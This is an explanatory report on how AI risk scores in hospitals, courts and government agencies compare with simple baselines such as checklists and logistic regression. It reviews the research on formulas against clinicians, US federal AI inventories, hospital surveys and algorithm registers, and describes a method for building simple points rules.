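# Comparing high-stakes AI deployments against simple non-AI baselines

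## What a baseline is and why simple ones are hard to beat

Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use software to score how likely a patient is to deteriorate, a defendant is to miss a court date, or a claim is to be fraudulent. A baseline is any other method that could do the same job on the same cases. Comparing an AI system with a baseline shows whether the system adds anything.

A hospital that is offered an AI warning score may already have a simple checklist. Nurses add up points at the bedside for signs such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and call a doctor when the total passes a limit. Because the checklist already predicts deterioration, the company selling the AI score would have to show that its score finds more of the patients who go on to deteriorate for the same number of calls to the doctor, or as many patients for fewer calls. The improvement should also be large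 enough to justify the cost of installing and maintaining the AI score.

### Four kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is to act on every case or on none, which requires no information about the individual. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand uses a similar baseline as his starting point, the "default rule" of putting every case in the larger class. If 10% of patients deteriorate, predicting that none will is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy figure of 90% means little on its own.

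A checklist or points rule is a fixed rule that a person can apply by hand. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) presents one for judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Age adds between 0 points (51 or older) and 8 (under 21), and earlier missed court dates add between 0 and 10. A defendant who scores below 10.5 is released without bail. For example, a 23-year-old who missed one court date scores 6 + 6 = 12 and faces bail, while a 40-year-old who missed two scores 2 + 8 = 10 and is released without it.

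A simple statistical model is a formula with few inputs, fitted to data. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It is similar to a checklist that assigns points. Jung and colleagues got the points for theirs by fitting a logistic regression, rescaling the weights and rounding them to whole numbers.

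Another baseline is the existing process, which is whatever decides the cases now, with its real errors and costs. It is usually staff following procedures. In the hospital, it is the nurses using the checklist rather than the checklist alone, since they may skip it on a busy night or overrule it when a patient's appearance worries them.

Logistic regression is hard to classify as AI or non-AI, since one firm may sell it as AI and another may use it as the simple baseline. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, mention linear and logistic regression among the established methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing". They also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can achieve. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected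 in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the regression passage concerns only aids to mathematical optimisation, and that a logistic regression used to decide who gets public benefits stays within the Act. Read literally, the performance clause has an odd result, because a product that turned out no better than a basic rule would stop counting as AI and fall outside the Act.

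The use of the label "AI" also changes over time. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, remarks that statistical prediction was called machine learning a decade ago and is called AI today. Defining the AI system and the baseline by their roles avoids a dispute over the label. The AI system is the product that someone proposes to deploy, whatever mathematics it uses, and the baseline is the alternative, so the same logistic regression could be the AI system in one comparison and the baseline in another.

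### One hundred patients

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 will deteriorate. Staff act on a case when its score is above a threshold, which the hospital can set at any level.

| Rule | Patients flagged | True cases among them | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Checklist | 20 | 7 | 70% | 35% |
| AI score, low threshold | 30 | 9 | 90% | 30% |
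| AI score, middle threshold | 20 | 7 | 70% | 35% |
| AI score, high threshold | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the rule flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, so a PPV of 35% means about two alarms in three are false. With the threshold in the middle, both rules flag 20 patients and find seven true cases. Just by moving the threshold, the company could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90% against the checklist's 70%, or a PPV of 50% against 35%.

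AUROC measures how well a score ranks patients by risk, without choosing a threshold. Pairing each of the 10 patients who deteriorate with each of the 90 who do not gives 900 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the patient who deteriorates has the higher score. The AI score orders 780 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score would give 1. AUROC is useful for comparing two scores, but it averages over thresholds that no ward would use and, unlike a measure called net benefit, does not account for the harm of a false alarm.

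### Clinicians against formulas

The idea that a short formula might be the baseline to beat is older than AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a person and the same short list of possible outcomes. He was comparing two ways of combining facts, in the head or by a fixed procedure. He was not comparing test scores with interviews, since an interviewer's impression can enter a formula as a rating.

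The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. By Recht's account, predictions based on this count were correct for 86% of the men rated likely to succeed and 51% of those rated likely to fail. Two prison psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they rated likely to succeed, and for 30% and 51% of those they rated likely to fail. They were undecided about many others.

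Meehl found about 20 such studies. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The clinicians did no better even when they had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades using an interview, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about each student's life. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record did about as well for women and better for men.

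A later count covered 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8, where "clearly" means a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. For a buyer of AI, a system that beats the staff has not been shown to be necessary, because a tally of 21 factors might have beaten them too.

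Recht thinks the contest is set up, though not dishonestly, in a way that favors the formula. Suppose the outcome happens for a fraction *q* of the people who share the same recorded data *x*. A method that uses only *x* must give them all the same prediction *p*. If the score is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 when the outcome happens and 0 when it does not, their average error is lowest at *p* = *q*. The best prediction is therefore a rate, and past rates are the natural estimate of it as long as the future resembles the past. Choosing a short list of outcomes, machine-readable data and scoring on averages more or less decides the contest in the formula's favor.

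Clinicians sometimes know relevant facts that the formula doesn't use. Meehl's own example was a professor with an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday who has just broken a leg. The clinician should overrule the formula there. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians and the formula score the same where they agree, so if clinicians were mostly right when they departed from the formula, they would score higher overall, and they do not. Some departures may still be good ones, with their benefit hidden by errors from weighing ordinary facts inconsistently. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the good departures from these errors.

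*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the psychological studies do not settle whether doctors should have to follow written guidelines, because accuracy at predicting whether a patient is ill is weak evidence of accuracy at estimating the probability of illness.

### Formulas with the wrong weights

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, asked how much fitting a model's weights mattered. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" if they come from intuition, equal weighting, or chance. For each data set, Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, built 10,000 models by putting the inputs on a common scale, fixing the direction of each one in advance (better test scores should mean better grades), and drawing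 the size of each weight at random. The figures below are correlations between predictions and actual outcomes, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
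| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did better than the judges in every row, though only barely in the first, and equal weights beat fitted ones in two of the three. The 0.19 for the admissions committee is based on only 23 students. Sample size probably explains why fitted weights did better for the psychiatric patients. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per input to beat equal ones. The psychiatric study had 11 inputs and 78 patients for each, while the grades study had 10 inputs and nine students for each. The faculty ratings study was close to the threshold, with three inputs and weights fitted on half the students.

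Simple models still need experts to choose the inputs and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated overall severity. The overall rating did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the recorded features did.

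Equal weighting is not always safe either. Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did best across their 136 studies and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

### Why the simple rule gets so close

Inputs carry overlapping information. A deteriorating patient tends to have a fast pulse, fast breathing and low blood pressure together, so the third sign mostly repeats the first two. Hand considers an idealised case in which every input has correlation τ with the outcome and ρ with every other input. Together, *d* inputs then explain a share *d*τ² / (1 + (*d* − 1)ρ) of the variation in the outcome. If τ = 0.5 and the inputs don't overlap (ρ = 0), four inputs explain all the variation. If ρ is also 0.5, the first input explains 25%, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4, and the total stays below 50% however many inputs are added.

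Overlap between inputs also makes their exact weights unimportant. Even for two unrelated inputs on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93. Statisticians call this the flat maximum, because quite large changes near the best weights reduce accuracy very little.

Recorded outcomes, such as those in hospital records and fraud files, also contain mistakes. Hand shows that even a small share of wrong labels pulls the apparent odds towards even, which makes the fine detail of the boundary between the classes hard to estimate. Much of that detail doesn't affect a yes-or-no decision anyway. If staff act only when a patient's risk reaches 20%, they make the same decision at 12% as at 18%.

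Jung and colleagues give a formula for this. They treat the simplification as random noise added to a good score with AUROC *A*, and assume that scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes. The new AUROC is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*) / √(1 + γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class. An AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.87 when γ = 0.25 and to 0.82 when γ = 1. Jung and colleagues still count 0.82 as comparable, which seems generous.

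Small samples hurt complicated models more than simple ones, because a model with many adjustable parts will fit accidents of the data. A complicated model's advantage can also fade over time. David Hand fitted a linear rule and a decision tree (a branching series of questions) to early borrowers at a British bank and applied both to later ones. The tree made less costly errors at first, but its advantage had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would have had to wait that long to learn who repaid, and could have started using the tree only at about the time its advantage disappeared.

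Finally, the available inputs limit how accurate any method can be. The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known demonstration. Its organisers gave 160 research teams data on over 4,000 American families, from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the best results at around 0.2 on a scale where 1 means explaining all the variation. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the winning model as hardly better than a simple baseline. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that we should expect such unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

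### When complexity pays

Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest methods, with the best published results on ten data sets. It achieved 85% to 100% of those results' improvement over the default rule.

In *Comment* (2006), the statistician Jerome Friedman accepted the numbers but objected to judging old methods by the share of the possible gain they capture. On one data set the old method captured 91% of that gain, yet its error rate was 8.3%, nearly six times the modern method's 1.4%. A post office whose address reader makes twice as many errors pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Friedman also pointed out that most modern methods can be set to be as simple as the user wants, and that older ones fail completely in fields such as bioinformatics, where there can be far more inputs than cases. Both points are right, so the value of the last few percentage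 points should be estimated before anyone dismisses them.

Jung and colleagues found such a gap in their own tests. Across 22 public data sets, points rules with at most five inputs had an average AUROC of 0.87, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.92 using every input available. Yet on 165,000 bail cases, a random forest with 64 inputs did almost no better than the checklist of age and missed court dates. So a very large data set does not by itself give a complex model much advantage. It helps when there is a complicated pattern that takes many cases to learn.

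Images are the clearest case where Dawes's argument does not apply, because it needs inputs that each point in a known direction. A brighter pixel is not a sign of a tumour, which is visible only in the arrangement of thousands of pixels, so no expert could choose a handful of pixels to add up into a score. Jung and colleagues left image recognition out of their tests. Free text is similar, because the meaning of a word in a nurse's note depends on the words around it. A points rule can use the note only after somebody has coded it into fields, which loses some of the information.

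Tables of ordinary records lack this kind of built-in structure. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) gives this as a main reason why deep neural networks have often done worse on tables than methods built from decision trees. *OmniTabBench* (2026) also contrasts the difficulty of tables with the revolution in work on images and text. Developers now offer tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance for use on new tables. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested such models in a medical simulation where the true risks were known, and the results were discouraging. A model is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 20% risk happen about a fifth of the time.

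The hospital should therefore find out what goes into the AI score. If the inputs are the same pulse, breathing and blood pressure that the nurses already add up, a large gain over the checklist would be surprising. A score that also draws on the nurses' notes or a chest X-ray uses information the checklist lacks.

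## How often deployed systems are compared with anything

A hospital can find out whether an AI score beats its checklist by running both on the same patients. No overall count seems to exist of how many hospitals or other organisations do this before they deploy a system. Governments and hospital associations have counted related practices, such as whether an agency tested its software or a hospital checked a model's accuracy, but an organisation can do either without comparing the system with a baseline.

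### The US federal inventory

Every year, US federal agencies report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how they are run. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the total at 3,611 but the rise at 105%, because it uses a lower figure for 2024. Part of the rise comes from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 largely because it added research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

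Agencies classed 445 of the uses, or 12%, as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, accounts for 215 of the 445.

When a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must also report how it manages the risks. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information. That figure counts any missing answer, whether about testing or appeals, and an agency may have done the work without reporting it.

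Even a complete inventory entry would not establish whether a system had been compared with anything. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists every field in the inventory. For an ordinary use, the agency describes the problem it wants the AI to solve, the benefits it expects, the system's outputs and the data behind the model. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency also answers nine questions, seven of them multiple-choice, about pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals, and consultation with users and the public.

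The inventory has no field for the result of a comparison with the existing process. An agency can report that it expects faster decisions without having timed its staff. It can also report pre-deployment testing whether it ran the software on a few old cases to see if it crashed, or ran it alongside caseworkers for six months and counted the errors of both. The two entries would look the same. Agencies carry out impact assessments under an OMB memorandum, and an assessment may well contain a comparison, but the inventory records only whether the agency completed the assessment. So OMB could collect all nine answers for every system and still not know how many agencies had used a baseline.

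### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses or end those uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and the results ranged from full compliance to no reply.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
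| Veterans Affairs | Answered all nine questions for 90 deployed uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though monitoring was still in progress and independent review incomplete |
| State | Retired one use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
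| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools, as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and did not reply |

The VA did the most testing. Its 90 deployed uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the obvious baseline for these is a doctor working without the tool. But a "yes" to the question about testing doesn't show whether anyone measured how many growths doctors found on their own.

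The VA's update also means the 85% figure is probably out of date. If all 90 entries are now complete, at most 355 of the 445 high-impact uses (80%) can still lack information, and the true share would be lower because many of the 445 are not deployed. Brookings presumably used an earlier version of the entries or counted some of the VA's answers as insufficient.

When an agency moves a system out of the riskier category, it no longer has to report on the system's testing, even though nobody has learned anything new about how well the system works. The change seems reasonable for a general office assistant such as Copilot, but other cases are more worrying. Brookings matched over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had put 175 of them in the riskier category both times, downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. Nine of the downgraded uses were law enforcement tools at the Justice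 Department, and the 32 included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The 2024 rules had also covered AI that significantly influenced a decision.

FedScoop counted another 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories OMB presumes to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the outlet that it is often hard to tell whether an AI system is the principal basis for a decision, because it usually informs a person who then decides. Most of the scores in this field are used this way. A caseworker who sees a fraud score of 90 may well open an investigation they would otherwise have skipped, and the only way to find out how often this happens is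 to compare caseworkers who see the score with caseworkers who don't. An agency can therefore exempt a system based on an untested assumption about its influence.

The only other way for agencies to avoid the requirements is a waiver from their own chief AI officer, which hardly any had used by April. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it did not class the tool as high-impact.

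### Hospital surveys

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers for the federal health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic records. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 71% had evaluated most or all of them. Another 15% did not know, which leaves about 3% that had evaluated none.

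These numbers are encouraging and much better than the federal ones, but hospitals were asked whether they had evaluated their models for "Model Accuracy (e.g., sensitivity or specificity)", not whether they had compared them with anything simpler. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a rule correctly leaves unflagged. In the example of 100 patients, a hospital could test only the AI score at its middle threshold and truthfully answer yes, without learning that the checklist does just as well.

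Hospitals also reported checking for bias (74% had done so in at least some models) and evaluating or monitoring models after installation (79%). The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) changed the wording of the monitoring question to "accuracy, bias or impact". Measuring a model's impact requires a baseline, because impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the model. But a hospital that monitors only accuracy gives the same answer as one that measures impact. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept AI in its current survey, so newer figures should follow.

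The 2025 questionnaire counts simple statistical models as AI too. It gives the example of APACHE IV, a formula for intensive care patients that uses no machine learning. Some hospitals may therefore have reported testing the kind of formula that ought to be the baseline.

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 76% of those belonging to a larger system had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Only 51% of the hospitals surveyed responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals with well-run testing programmes may have been more likely to respond, which weighting cannot correct for. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, who may be responsible for the models.

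The results also depend on how the answers are grouped. For 2023, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 63% evaluated most or all. The University of Minnesota, summarising a *Health Affairs* study of the same year's survey, gives 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The Minnesota team probably counted only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models. Comparing its 61% with the 82% for 2024 would suggest a big improvement in a single year, but the share of hospitals that evaluated any models rose only from 80% to 82%.

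Clinical trials can't show how often deployed AI systems are compared with anything. A review of clinical AI trials can show whether researchers tested a system against doctors, an older score or nothing, but it covers only the systems they chose to study and report on, and a hospital may be using quite different ones.

### Registers in other countries

The UK comes closest to asking how deployed systems compare with the alternatives. Under the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a public body that uses an algorithm to help make decisions about people fills in a record for publication. The record has fields for the "previous process", "alternatives considered" and the model's performance, which together could hold a full comparison.

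The government's guidance includes a worked example in which a fictional council uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. The council describes its "previous process" as a complicated set of spreadsheets that only one member of staff fully understands. Under "alternatives considered", it says it rejected keeping them because they might fail if that person left. That is a good reason to replace them, but the council also lists fewer errors as a benefit of the algorithm without giving an error rate for either system. Its entry on performance covers whether the software runs without errors and meets its objectives, whether children of different sexes and religions get their preferred schools at similar rates, and how often staff override the result or parents win an appeal. Appeals had also exposed mistakes under the old process, so the council could have compared appeals before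 and after the change, but it does not. A department could therefore follow the example and fill in every field without comparing its algorithm with anything.

Central government has had to use the standard since 2024. However, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that departments write their own records, no regulator reviews them, and there is no penalty for leaving one out. China's system is much stricter, since a company that fails to register can be stopped from launching its product, but the self-assessment that companies submit is about security.

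No one appears to have published a count of what departments write under "alternatives considered". *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) found 133 UK records, few enough for one person to read in a few days. The paper compared 8,368 records from registers covering 72 countries, looking for 23 kinds of information. The UK records were almost entirely complete on the items checked, while the US inventory had more fields but averaged only 54.9% completion. The 23 items were broad ones that many registers share, such as the data a system uses and who developed it, and did not include the process the system replaced. The closest item was external evaluation, for which only the French and US registers had a field, but an external evaluator might only check the code for security flaws rather than compare the system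 with a baseline.

Canada's federal register, which opened in November 2025, contains a few actual comparisons with a baseline. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 systems in it for *Bureaucratic Silences*. Some entries, including those for the legal research tools Westlaw Edge and Lexis+ AI, describe pilots in which staff are comparing the AI's output with ordinary human work before full deployment. Das and colleagues give these pilots as examples but do not count them. They also found many entries that promise accuracy or efficiency without mentioning error. The examples are mostly office tools, and 86% of the systems in the register are for internal use, so the pilots are a poor guide to what happens with systems that score members of the public.

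### Claims about saved time

Any claim that AI saves time compares it with the existing process. Such claims are influential in Britain, where government estimates put the savings from AI and other digital technology in public services at up to £45 billion a year. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, published a briefing on the evidence for these claims.

In *Measuring up*, Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, describes the main problems. Some studies ask workers to estimate how much time AI has saved them, although people are known to be bad at reporting how they spend their time. The baseline in such a study is a worker's memory of how long the job used to take, and because workers have no option to report that a task took longer with AI, the study cannot show that the old way was faster. Other studies divide jobs into tasks and use AI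 to judge which of them AI could do, often without consulting the people who do them. The researchers in those studies observe neither the old process nor the new one.

Researchers also rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology or return after a pilot to see whether the benefit lasted. Most studies measure time or money but not the quality of the service, according to Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, a news report on the briefing. The institute's own research with social workers shows what a comparison of minutes per transcript would miss. AI transcription seemed to save them time, but they varied widely in how long they spent checking the transcripts, and some managers suggested that the savings might go into larger caseloads.

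The institute does not reject the technology, and Parker sees some cause for optimism in the transcription research. The institute's criticism covers only published studies, which are a small and unusual sample. They leave out departments that install a tool without studying it.

### Not done or not published

When a public record contains no comparison, the agency may not have made one, or may have made one without publishing it. Friedler noticed that the VA had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. She told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care and choosing to release less detail, but that the missing detail gave her less confidence in it.

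Governments can lawfully withhold some information about their AI systems. US agencies can leave a use out of the public inventory on the same grounds that would let them refuse a freedom of information request, though OMB forbids them to do so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section. Outsiders will be unable to count those systems, let alone any comparisons made with them. The UK guidance warns departments that too much detail about a fraud detection tool could help people evade it. This is a fair reason to keep the inputs secret, but it hardly applies to the result of a comparison, because fraudsters would learn very little from knowing that a tool finds seven in ten false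 claims and that staff used to find five.

The hospital survey is more useful here than any register because it also covers work that hospitals have not published. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated some of their models for accuracy and 15% did not know, so the share that had tested a model against a baseline on their own patients could be anywhere from zero to 97%. Asking hospitals what they compared their models with would narrow this range considerably. The published records on government systems are not enough to estimate even a range.

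## Choosing and building the baselines

A hospital that compares an AI score with "the checklist" could mean the checklist printed in its manual, the totals its nurses wrote down, or a better checklist built from its own records. The result may depend on which it picks, so the hospital should choose its baselines in a set order. It should first write down the decision and the action that follows, then describe the existing process as it really runs, list the rules already in use, and build the strongest simple rule its data allow. It should settle all of this before anyone sees the AI's results.

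### The decision and the action

The written decision should state who does what, when, and on what information. For the warning score, it might read, "Each time a nurse records a patient's vital signs, the nurse decides whether to call a doctor to the bedside." A model that predicts who will die within a month can't serve as a baseline here, even if it is very accurate, because a nurse can't use it to decide whether to call now.

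How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the action taken in response. Northeastern University's *Beyond Accuracy* describes software that searches the news on behalf of Pregnancy Justice, a US group that tracks criminal charges related to pregnancy. About two in five of the articles it returned were irrelevant, so the developers tried to reduce that number, partly by raising the threshold for returning an article. The group's staff then explained that they wanted the irrelevant articles because they helped them follow related policy debates. The developers could have learned this before their experiments by asking what the staff did with each article.

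### The existing process as it runs

Staff often don't follow the manual. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) checked 16,795 sets of vital signs from 200 surgical patients in Oxford. The ward's checklist required an alert if the total score reached 4 or any one sign scored 3. Nurses recorded a high enough score for only two-thirds of the 1,554 sets that should have led to an alert. They made the most mistakes when a patient first became unstable. After a run of zero scores, they wrongly scored the first set that should have been above zero 55% of the time.

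The hospital therefore needs two versions of its checklist baseline, one with the totals nurses wrote down and one with the correct totals, calculated by computer from the same vital signs. If the AI score beats the first version but only ties with the second, the hospital could get the whole improvement by automating the addition. A children's hospital automated its own warning score after audits found frequent mistakes. According to *AutoPEWS*, the automated scores were more accurate than the manual ones and predicted deterioration equally well.

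Some of the nurses' mistakes may have reflected good judgement. In Oxford, 14.7% of the mistaken alerts came just before a set of vital signs that justified an alert, compared with 4.2% of the correctly scored sets that needed no alert. Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff noticed deterioration before it affected the score.

There may also be a more ordinary explanation. A nurse is more likely to record a 4 by mistake when the correct total is 3 than when it is 0, and a patient at 3 is more likely to reach 4 by the next check. The 14.7% also represents only 17 of 116 alerts.

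Outcomes also depend on how staff respond to a score. In one study covered by the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, staff miscalculated the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which British hospitals use, for 18.9% of patients and responded inadequately in 25.9% of cases. Even if an AI tool on the same ward calculates its score correctly, staff may respond just as inadequately.

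An evaluator who dropped records with missing data would exclude many of the patients who most needed a doctor. In Oxford, 22% of the sets lacked a vital sign or its points, and these were twice as likely as complete sets to warrant an alert (15.1% against 7.6%).

Where staff decide by judgement instead of a chart, an evaluator can fit a simple model to their past decisions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who ruled on whether defendants could go free without cash bail. For 17 of them, a small decision tree reproduced at least 85% of the rulings. That figure overstates the trees' success, because always predicting refusal would match 82.5% of all rulings, and the 85% excludes rulings that no good tree could explain.

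Manchanda and colleagues' comparison of similar cases is more useful to an evaluator. Each magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One magistrate's decisions are therefore a poor guide to the others', so the baseline should include decisions by everyone who does the job. The researchers also read the files for a sample of the unexplained rulings. Every one involved a data error, charges in another county, or a detail from the hearing that was missing from the database. An AI system trained on that database would lack the same facts.

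### The rules already in use

The evaluator next lists every rule that staff use or could easily adopt, including official checklists, older software, spreadsheets and rules of thumb. Staff may not think of a habit such as "always check on anyone just back from surgery" as a rule, so the evaluator has to ask about such habits.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a series of increasingly advanced baselines for systems that control networks of drones. The series starts with rules of thumb, such as connecting each user to the nearest drone, and moves through established engineering methods and simple learning methods to strong rival systems. Beating a rule of thumb shows that some kind of optimisation helps, but only a comparison with strong rivals can show that the new design is better than other advanced ones. This advice applies well beyond drone networks, though a hospital mostly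 needs the simpler baselines, since it wants to know whether to buy anything at all.

### The strongest simple rule

The rules in use may be poor, so the evaluator should also try to build a better one. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020), the published version of a 2017 preprint, explains a method for doing this called "select, regress and round".

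Before starting, the evaluator turns each input into yes-or-no categories, for example by splitting pulse rates into low, medium and high. The method then has three steps:

1. **Select.** Start with no inputs and add them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit, until there are *k* of them (five, say).
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression to those inputs. Jung and colleagues use a version called the lasso, which shrinks weights towards zero and can drop an input altogether.
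3. **Round.** Choose a maximum number of points, *M*. Multiply every weight by *M*, divide by the largest weight (ignoring minus signs), and round to the nearest whole number.

Suppose the regression gives weights of 1.3 for fast breathing, 0.9 for low blood pressure and 0.5 for a fast pulse. To make the largest weight worth 3 points, the evaluator multiplies each weight by 3/1.3, which gives 3, 2.08 and 1.15. These round to 3, 2 and 1 points. A patient with fast breathing and a fast pulse scores 4.

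| Maximum points | Fast breathing (1.3) | Low blood pressure (0.9) | Fast pulse (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

A maximum of 1 drops the pulse, and a maximum of 2 gives it the same weight as blood pressure. A maximum of 10 stays closest to the fitted weights but makes the addition harder. Jung and colleagues recommend trying several small values of *k* and *M* and weighing accuracy against simplicity.

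To set a threshold, the evaluator looks up how often the outcome happened at each total score in the data used to build the rule. If 20% of patients who scored 4 deteriorated, and the hospital wants a doctor to see anyone with a risk that high, the nurse calls a doctor for any patient who scores 4 or more.

Experts should also check the inputs, because a rule that the organisation would refuse to use is not a realistic alternative. For bail, the automatic selection included unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer, and Jung and colleagues dropped both after talking to prosecutors.

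On the 21 public data sets in the published version, rules with at most five inputs and a maximum weight of 3 scored about five points of AUROC below random forests, as they had in the preprint. Most of that loss came from adding up inputs separately instead of looking for combinations, since the rules did about as well as a logistic regression with every input, and rounding lost less than one percentage point. All the additive models did badly on a data set about chess endgames, where the value of a piece's position depends on where the other pieces are. SLIM, a method that searches for the best whole-number weights directly, was no more accurate than select, regress and round (86% of cases correct for both), even with up to six hours of computing per model.

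The rounded rules are less reliable as probability estimates. Their estimates differed from the full lasso model's by about six percentage points on average, which could matter if the hospital's threshold is a 20% risk.

Five points of AUROC could be the AI product's whole advantage, so the evaluator should also fit a random forest or similar model to the same records. Nobody could apply such a model by hand, but the software is free, and if the model is as accurate as the product, the hospital can get the same accuracy more cheaply.

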